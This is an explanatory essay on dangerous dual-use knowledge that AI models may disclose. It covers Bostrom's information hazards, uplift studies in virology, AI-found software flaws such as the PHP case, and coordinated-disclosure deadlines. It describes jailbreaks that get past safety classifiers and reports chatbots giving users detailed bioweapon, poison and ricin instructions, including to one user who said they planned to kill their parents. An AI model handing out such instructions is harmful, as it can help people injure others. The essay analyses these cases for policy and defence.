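# Managing dangerous technical knowledge that AI systems might disclose before fixes exist

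## What an information hazard is and what a fix would be

AI systems can find, hold and explain technical knowledge that helps people cause serious harm. Some of it concerns software errors, and some concerns biological, chemical or other weapons. Most of it also has good uses, so specialists call it dual-use knowledge. A programmer cannot repair an error without knowing where it is, and a vaccine researcher has to know how a virus spreads. AI companies, researchers and governments have to decide what to disclose, to whom and when. Those decisions depend largely on whether anyone can fix the weakness that makes the knowledge dangerous, and on how long the fix takes.

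### A flaw in PHP and a protocol for a virus

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, an open-source programming language, released patches for two vulnerabilities that had been in the code for decades. A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported that nearly 70% of websites use PHP and that an attacker could take control of a vulnerable server without a password.

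According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of the two flaws using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found both independently. Before the public announcement, PHP's maintainers led the work on a fix while OpenAI, Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others prepared further protections. The effort took about two months. After the announcement, officials in countries including the United States and Japan told companies to install the patch or consider taking their sites offline, and parts of Wikipedia went down for a while. Because Wiz also found Calif's flaw, Calif could not have kept it secret just by staying silent.

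The other case, from biology, is a study described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). People without a scientific background tried to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus from scratch. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

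Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 1 to 4. Odds 4.7 times as high correspond to a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times the original rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* therefore probably overstates the effect in stating that models make success almost five times more likely. A feasible protocol is also still a long way from a virus, and how much an answer adds to what people could find anyway (its uplift) is a separate question. But the direction of the result is clear enough, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it covers, which were released no later than October 2025.

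Once a website owner installs the PHP patch, attackers cannot use those two flaws against the site, even if someone publishes a complete description of them. The human body cannot be patched this way, so a correct explanation of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous until people have some other protection against it.

### Bostrom's definition

This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and can either do harm itself or enable someone to do harm. Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by what gets passed on, and three of his categories matter most for AI.

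A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that gives a capable person enough to start from. Bostrom's example is the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, from which a well-prepared team could work out the rest. He added that just showing that something is possible can help others repeat it.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so anything that narrows the search helps an adversary. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon. This category is easy to neglect, but it fits AI systems rather well, because a model that picks the most effective of a hundred published methods spares an adversary the search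 without revealing any secret.

Secrecy can also backfire by drawing attention to what it hides. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A clumsy safeguard on a model could presumably have the same effect. If the model refuses one narrow question in a field it otherwise discusses freely, the refusal shows an adversary where to look.

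Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large. Where some response is necessary, the alternatives to secrecy include investing less in discovering certain things and, when the danger comes from incomplete information, publishing more. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he cited Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that openness makes a country stronger even in narrowly military terms. Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious the harms are, so his categories help describe a case but don't settle what to do about it.

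The definition covers only true information. Misinformation can also do damage, but its remedy is correction, which cannot make a true statement harmless. A model that gets its biology wrong is therefore less of an information hazard than one that gets it right, so the hazard grows as models become more reliable.

Private data are a harder case, since a person's medical file or home address is true and can enable harm. Bostrom's scheme can include them, as he imagined a twenty-first-century Stalin whose security service searches citizens' emails. Private data can harm the people they describe, and the usual protections are consent, deletion and privacy law. These don't protect people from technical knowledge about flaws and weapons, which can hurt people it doesn't describe.

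People also use the term too loosely. A post written for the research group Convergence Analysis says that some readers apply it only to knowledge that harms the person who learns it, which is a small part of what Bostrom meant. The post also says that an information hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be one even if the technology later proves safe. It recommends the term "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the label to all of biological research. That advice is sensible, because a label that covers a whole science gives no reason to treat one result differently from another.

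### Where an AI system holds or produces dangerous knowledge

A model learns from training data: text, code, images or scientific measurements. Much of this material comes from public sources, which include hazardous information. Bostrom noted in 2011 that anyone could look up the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens. A model would learn far more from some data than from others. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported experts' warning that data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make it easier for a model's users to create dangerous pathogens. A developer can leave out such material only before training.

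Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A large model has billions of them, and a piece of knowledge can't simply be deleted from them. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Many companies keep their weights on computers they control, and customers send requests and get answers. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they cannot recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute, drawing on outside data, put the gap between the best closed and the best open models at four to eight months in late 2025. If that gap holds, knowledge that only a closed model can explain today will be available from an open one within a year.

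Most people encounter a model's knowledge through its answers. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests, so it is much more valuable to an attacker than a trick that works once. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort needed to get past them varied enormously. For certain kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months apart from it. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the classifier off, so getting past that safeguard can take almost no effort.

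Finally, AI systems can produce knowledge that nobody had before. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them, and built many of the exploits, without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In biology, Bettelheim and Owens describe a Stanford team that used a different type of generative AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any in nature.

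A developer cannot filter a discovery of this kind out of the training data, because it was never there. But very few people know about it at first, so they can choose whom to tell, which is not possible when an answer repeats a textbook.

### Three kinds of fix

Sometimes people can remove the weakness that makes knowledge dangerous, for example by patching software. This is the best kind of fix because it makes the knowledge harmless instead of trying to contain it. OpenAI, describing its security programme Daybreak, notes that a vulnerability report protects nobody by itself. People still have to confirm the flaw, understand its effects, write and test a patch, coordinate the disclosure and help others install the patch.

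"Before the fix" can therefore mean before a patch exists or before a particular owner has installed it. An embargo, an agreed period in which only those who must fix a flaw know about it, covers only the first. In the PHP case, attackers were active in both periods. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches, and mass activity soon after the release, with many servers still running outdated versions of PHP. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes attacks on a smaller scale but also confirms that they took place.

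Defenders used to have extra time in this period because knowing about a flaw was not enough to exploit it. Wiz's researchers said that exploiting the PHP flaws took an exceptionally complex chain of steps. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that defenders had always relied on the gap between knowing about a flaw and being able to exploit it, and that this gap was closing fast. If AI systems can write exploits as well as find flaws, waiting a week to install a patch is riskier for an owner than it used to be.

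A developer can also repair the model's safeguards. When someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the classifier on examples of it or close the accounts of the people who used it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic stopped the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. Five of the cases involved possible support for biological weapons. In two of those, Bettelheim and Owens report, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a pathogen in the laboratory to study it. Anthropic found it hard to determine intent, since the same work can serve medicine or a weapons programme and a sophisticated user can hide the motive. A better classifier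 only partly solves that problem. Anthropic argued that it also needs to know who is asking and from which institution.

For this kind of repair, "before the fix" is the time between someone's first use of a jailbreak and the developer blocking it. The repair can be quick because a company that runs its own model can change the safeguard for every user at once, whereas a website stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update. But the repair closes only one route to the knowledge, which remains as dangerous as before. It cannot take back answers that people have already received, and it has no effect on copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

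The remaining defences are slow. Protection against a pathogen may require a vaccine, which scientists have to develop and test before manufacturers and health services can deliver it. Synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check orders for dangerous sequences, makes it harder to build something physical from the knowledge. Researchers have warned that AI models can design sequences that screening software misses, so screening needs constant upkeep. Fixes in computing can be slow too. A cipher is a mathematical method for scrambling data so that only the intended reader can recover them. If someone finds a general way to break a widely used cipher, every system that relies on it has to switch to another, and an attacker who recorded messages before the switch can still read them.

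The period before a fix can last for years and may have no clear end. A vaccine, for example, protects only the people who have had it, and only against the pathogens it covers. A 90-day agreement to keep quiet makes sense when a patch will be ready on day 80, but much less sense when the defence is a decade away or nobody has started on it.

A single incident can call for more than one of these repairs. Suppose a universal jailbreak gets a model to explain a step in making a pathogen. The jailbreak is like a software flaw, in that once the developer has blocked it, a published description of it is of little use to an attacker. The explanation stays dangerous until a slower defence is in place. Software flaws can also be slow to fix. If nobody maintains a device, or its maker has gone out of business, a patch may never reach it even if one exists. The remaining fix is to replace the device,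 which can take as long as replacing a cipher.

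## Whether an answer adds to what is already public

A refusal protects nobody if the person asking can read the same thing in a library book. It can also hinder legitimate work, because many people who ask about pathogens and toxins are students, doctors or researchers. A developer deciding whether to block an answer therefore needs to estimate roughly how much it adds to what people could find anyway. This matters most in biology, where a fix may be years away.

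### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with a model and what the same person could do with other available tools and sources. To measure it, researchers usually give a model to one of two similar groups and compare how many people in each complete a task. They may report the gap in percentage points or the ratio of the two success rates. A ratio can sound alarming even when both rates are tiny, because an increase from one success in a million attempts to three counts as threefold uplift.

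Marginal risk is the extra harm expected from a model, or from one kind of answer, compared with an otherwise identical world without it. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. As a made-up example, if ten people a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. A model that doubles the chance of success raises this to 0.2. If the model also leads ten more people to try, by making an attack look feasible, the figure rises to 0.4. An experiment that assigns the task to volunteers can detect the higher chance of success but not the extra attempts.

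Risk therefore doesn't rise in proportion to uplift. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future laboratory study found fivefold uplift from AI. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it's reasonable to expect risk to rise by less than uplift when other obstacles remain.

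The size of the uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. Compared with a search engine, the uplift includes the time the user saves finding and sorting pages. A good textbook has already done much of that sorting, so compared with a textbook the uplift is mostly the answers to follow-up questions. Compared with a weaker model, it may be only a lower rate of mistakes. An expert friend is the hardest to beat, because a friend with laboratory experience can watch someone work and correct their technique. But a friend may ask what the project is for, refuse to keep helping or call the police. Most would-be attackers presumably have no such friend, so a model could add a lot for them even if it is a worse teacher.

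The baseline also moves as other models improve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of novices can do some task with a search engine, 3% with the best model one year, 4% with the best model the next year and 5% the year after. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds one percentage point to what was already available, yet together the models have more than doubled the success rate. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI, avoids this problem, but it becomes less realistic every year now that search engines show answers written by AI.

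How much an answer adds also depends on whether competitors' models refuse the same question. One company's refusal prevents very little if four other companies' models answer, but if all five refuse, the first to start answering adds a great deal. A company that points to its rivals' answers may therefore be right that its own model adds little risk, even though all five could reduce the total risk by refusing together. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the information it provides is hard to make less available again.

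### The argument that it is already public

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, gives an example that supports the sceptics. Members of the armed group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a lot and then used them in an attack. Pearl points out that a reputable book would probably have helped them too, and he suspects that, for now, reliable books are more dangerous than AI models.

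This extends to a general defence of answering only if the facts are available, anyone able to use them could find them, and a model adds nothing by selecting, assembling and troubleshooting.

In biology the facts are often already public, as Bostrom noted about pathogen genomes. This isn't the case when a model discovers something new, such as an unknown software flaw. Knowing that facts are public is also less useful than it seems, because they can be scattered over hundreds of papers, some of them wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described an exercise in which researchers asked undergraduates to find out, with a chatbot's help, how to obtain a virus that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four candidates, found detailed protocols and recommended ways around a lack of skill. Much of this came from published work, but the chatbots narrowed it down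 to a shortlist and a plan, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's scheme. The exercise is weak evidence of uplift, though, because it didn't measure what similar students would have found in an hour with a search engine.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) They gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved. Some participants could use several leading models of 2025, and the rest had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them, a rise of roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most of the people with only the internet did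 not find the answers, even with plenty of time.

The exception was a long virology task for which the researchers gave everyone the published paper describing the underlying method. The group without models scored 0.582 and the group with them scored 0.534, which is no real difference. This may be because much of a model's value lies in finding the right source, and that value disappears once someone has the source. The result is less reliable because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

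Help with troubleshooting is harder to dismiss as a kind of search. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. On the same test, the Virology Capabilities Test, Zhang's novices scored 0.051 with the internet alone and 0.277 with models, while experts without AI scored 0.222. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. These comparisons somewhat favour the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and just ten novices from non-scientific backgrounds worked on the written questions. They are still evidence against the premise that models only repeat what a user could have looked up, since the experts could look things up too.

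According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can increasingly run some biological design workflows on their own, whereas earlier models could only explain the tools. Agents also let experts test many more designs, so comparing these agents with a textbook misses most of what they add.

A defender of the argument can still reasonably reply that dangerous biology takes more than correct answers. Perhaps people who need a chatbot to find a protocol would also fail to carry it out, because they lack tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. If that is right, a model could raise its users' scores on every written test without making any of them more dangerous.

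### A trial in a real laboratory

The best test of this reply so far is a randomised trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, they randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers would not hide what they could do. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search results, and neither group could ask anyone outside the trial for help.

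The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a well-equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

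The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, and the estimate is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

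The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the four main laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with models than without. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks put the uplift for a typical task at 1.42-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

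The trial was also too small, given the success rates it observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, while outside forecasters guessed 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

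Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the model group came to see the models as less useful, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped. These results fit the tacit-knowledge explanation, since a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a workspace sterile better than text can.

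But part of the failure came from using the wrong materials or methods, rather than from poor laboratory skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a further co-author from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task in the group with access to models. The original coding counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them produced the right DNA, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked.

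Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original coding implied. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with the correct materials. Even so, choosing the materials was a purely computational step, and the models often gave bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, which is fairly plausible, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

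Another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, disputes how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is. Jia, Bostock, Mak and four co-authors argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have.

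Hong's trial supports them in part. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence in eight weeks, in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and link the steps together, none of which the trial required. Linking the steps without a mistake may be hard even if each basic skill is easy to learn. However, an attacker might have more than eight weeks.

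The trial excluded anyone with substantial experience, and these may be the people who matter most. It therefore did not measure what a model adds for a trained biologist, who already has the tacit knowledge and can spot bad advice. Some of the specialists in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* thought chatbots could be especially dangerous in the hands of such people. The premise that anyone able to use the facts could find them is most plausible for experts, but a model could still help them when they get stuck outside a narrow specialty. The troubleshooting scores suggest that models are good at this.

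The tacit-knowledge reply therefore supports only the conclusion that, in mid-2025, a chatbot was unlikely to enable a beginner to build a virus. It does not show that an answer is harmless just because its contents are already public. The reply gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, and it is also weaker for threats that need little laboratory skill, where finding and understanding the instructions may be most of the work.

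### What ChatGPT's users asked, and what OpenAI did

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that it had given some of them detailed answers. OpenAI said that most of the questions concerned poisons. Pearl recounts that, according to people familiar with the matter, experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Employees said that a high school biology student could have followed some of the instructions.

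Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported in July 2025 that OpenAI thought its ChatGPT Agent might be able to help novices create biological threats. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarising the Journal's account, adds that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer for a similar reason. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating in the autumn. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

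That concern is legitimate, and a company can have good reason to lower a rating, for example if tests find less uplift than it feared. The case for caution was that the tests were inconclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

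OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that no US federal law required it to. OpenAI replied that it refers such questions to law enforcement when it judges them credible, real-world dangers. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

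These transcripts are good evidence that the safeguards failed, at least sometimes, and that some people want this kind of help. The number of users is hard to interpret. Hundreds is a tiny share of a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the count includes only those OpenAI detected or otherwise knew about. Some may have been just curious or testing the system.

The transcripts are much weaker evidence of uplift because they have no comparison group. An expert can judge an answer accurate even if it adds nothing to what is in a library book. A reviewer also can't tell from the text whether the user could have carried out the instructions. The same problem affects the transcripts that scientists shared with The New York Times in April 2026. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, summarized that kind of reporting and said developers had replied that the examples do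 not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to do harm. The developers may be right, but transcripts can't confirm or refute their claim.

Reviewers could get closer to an answer by giving the same questions to people with only a search engine and the same amount of time, then asking experts to rate both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model. They could also look for places where a user was stuck and the model helped them continue, since a book is least likely to help there. Both methods would still test only written instructions, which Hong's trial suggests are a poor guide to success in the laboratory.

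Uplift may be the wrong test for deciding whether to call the police. In *부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*, the South Korean journalist 김 (2026) described a user who asked ChatGPT in early 2026 how to make ricin, a banned toxin, and said it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. If those instructions were already in a book, the answer may have added little to what the user could do, but the user had still said they planned to kill their parents.

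## Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Software security already has an established practice, called coordinated disclosure, for deciding whom to tell about a flaw and when. Whoever finds the flaw tells the product's maker privately and the public later. Security researchers developed this practice when people found flaws slowly and by hand. AI tools have made the search much faster, and in November 2026 Google's Project Zero team and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines for repairs.

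### From discovery to installation

The process starts when a person or an AI tool notices code that an attacker might be able to misuse. The finder first reproduces the fault and checks that an attacker could reach it. These checks matter more with AI tools, which can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist and waste a maintainer's time. The finder then reports the flaw privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer project responsible for the software), and the embargo begins. If nobody replies, the finder can ask a coordinator, such as a national computer emergency team, to find the right people.

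The vendor's engineers write a patch, test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release it. Around the same time, the vendor publishes an advisory that lists the vulnerable versions. The finder may publish the full technical details that day or some weeks later. Owners then have to install the patch.

Some finders skip the embargo and publish everything at once, which is called full disclosure. Users can protect themselves immediately, for example by switching off the faulty feature, and the vendor has a strong reason to hurry. But attackers see the report at the same time, before a patch exists. At the other extreme, a finder can keep the flaw secret indefinitely, or tell only the vendor and let the vendor choose the publication date. This avoids informing attackers, but it doesn't protect users from those who find the flaw themselves. A fixed deadline is a compromise.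 The vendor gets private notice and a set number of days to fix the flaw, and then the finder publishes even if no patch is ready.

### How 90 days became the norm

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of flaws and passed them to vendors. Critics complained that it kept flaws quiet for too long, and from 1993 some researchers used a mailing list called Bugtraq to publish full details of the flaws they found. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a default deadline of 45 days for disclosing flaws to the public.

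The 90-day norm comes mainly from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Before then, Google's researchers had let vendors set the disclosure date for more than a decade (Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, vendors working under the deadline had fixed 95.5% of the flaws the team reported in time, and 95 flaws had become public without a patch. These figures don't show what vendors would have done without a deadline. But one vendor became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates in response to the policy.

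The early deadline was strict. Tech Brew recalls a dispute in 2015 after Google applied it and published a flaw in a Microsoft product. One vendor's monthly update was due two days after a deadline expired. Project Zero then introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a patch. Google (2015) argued that deadlines work best "when enforced consistently", and reported that vendors had fixed 95% of recent flaws within 90 days. That percentage covered only flaws that vendors had already fixed, so it somewhat overstated how often they met the deadline.

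From 2021 Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the patch. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it publicly announces each flaw report within about a week, naming the product but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025).

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule with a simpler one called "Full X" (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when the patch appears. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The new rule removes the grace period but keeps exceptions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, flaws that others have made public, and cases where the vendor asks for earlier publication. The team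 will still grant rare extensions.

This changes what a vendor gains by patching quickly. Under the old rule, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, which meant day 50 for a vendor that patched on day 20 and day 119 for one that patched on day 89. Now it publishes on day 90 in both cases, so the faster vendor's customers have 70 days to install the patch and the slower vendor's customers have one. Project Zero will still track whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but it no longer has to determine this before publishing. Silvanovich reports that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which makes negotiating over each one impractical.

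### What a deadline is for, and what vendors fear

A vendor pays most of the cost of a repair, while its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. If nobody outside knows about the flaw, the vendor can delay the repair without losing business. A disclosure deadline gives it a reason to act sooner. The deadline also helps users whose vendor never responds, because they learn that they should stop using the product or find a way to protect it.

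Vendors reply that publication before a patch helps attackers, and that some repairs take a long time. The vendors Project Zero reports to most often told it that they worried mainly about a sudden cut in the time allowed. They also warned that engineers might fix a flaw that has a deadline before a more serious flaw that has none, and that a vendor that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich's gradual schedule is a concession to these concerns.

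Haste can also produce bad patches. In November 2026, Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency all had outages within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites press reports that the rush to patch was breaking things. This evidence is plausible but uneven, since Microsoft, for example, blamed a routine effort to reroute traffic.

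Project Zero argued that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws made little difference to what attackers could do. In its experience, turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of further work, and anyone skilled enough to do it could usually find another flaw. AI weakens this argument because attackers now exploit flaws faster, according to Silvanovich herself. The argument also depended on the number of unfixed flaws being small. If thousands of reports reach their deadlines without a patch, attackers will have much more to choose from.

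### A model of secret exposure

How much a long embargo protects users depends on how soon attackers find the flaw for themselves. Suppose they do so independently, at a constant rate of r per day. The chance that they still haven't found it after t days is exp(-rt). If the vendor releases a patch D days after the report, the chance that attackers have the flaw by then is:

1 - exp(-rD)

Users face secret exposure from the day attackers find the flaw until day D. Adding up the chance that attackers already have it at each moment of the embargo gives the expected number of days of exposure:

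D - (1 - exp(-rD))/r

At a rate of 1/365 per day, attackers would take a year on average to find the flaw, and at 1/30 per day they would take a month. Both rates are invented for illustration.

| Days until the patch | Chance attackers have it (r = 1/365) | Expected days of exposure (r = 1/365) | Chance attackers have it (r = 1/30) | Expected days of exposure (r = 1/30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 22% | 10 | 95% | 61 |
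| 60 | 15% | 5 | 86% | 34 |
| 45 | 12% | 3 | 78% | 22 |
| 30 | 8% | 1 | 63% | 11 |

The model assumes that no attacker knows about the flaw on the day of the report, that nobody leaks it, that the rate stays the same, and that every owner installs the patch on day D. In practice, an attacker may have known about the flaw for years. The rate could also jump when a more capable AI model comes out, since many people would use it to search the same code within days.

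The table overstates the benefit of short deadlines because it assumes that vendors meet them. Suppose a vendor would take 90 days to fix a flaw if left alone, and the finder is considering a deadline of 30. If the vendor meets that deadline, expected exposure falls by 9 days at the slow rate and by 50 days at the fast one. If the vendor still needs 90 days, the finder publishes an unfixed flaw on day 30, and anyone can use it for the next 60 days. Compared with staying silent until the patch, that adds 51 days of exposure at the slow rate but only about 10 at the fast one, because attackers would probably have had the flaw by then anyway.

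So at the slow rate the shorter deadline reduces expected exposure only if the vendor has at least an 85% chance of meeting it, while at the fast rate a 16% chance is enough. This calculation treats a day on which one attacker secretly has the flaw as equal to a day on which everyone can read about it, which understates the harm of publication. If a day of public knowledge does five times as much harm, the vendor needs an 83% chance of meeting the deadline even at the fast rate. Faster rediscovery therefore makes the case for short deadlines much stronger, but a finder still has to estimate how often vendors will meet them. Project Zero's 95.5% record isn't a reliable basis for that estimate, because vendors had at least 90 days.

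Nobody seems to have measured r well. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no number. The PHP case is consistent with that, since Wiz independently found a flaw that Calif had already found. But even at the slow rate, a rediscovery within two months would happen about 15% of the time. Both finders were also defenders, while the model depends on the rate for attackers, who don't announce what they find.

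### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules

AI companies now find flaws in other people's software on a large scale, so they need their own disclosure policies. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. It based the 90-day limit on the assumptions that repairs moved at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw, and it now considers both out of date.

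Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a maintainer who is making progress to ask for 14 more days before disclosure. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is 7 days, which may be extended by another 7. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch appears before publishing full technical details, although it may share less detailed information sooner.

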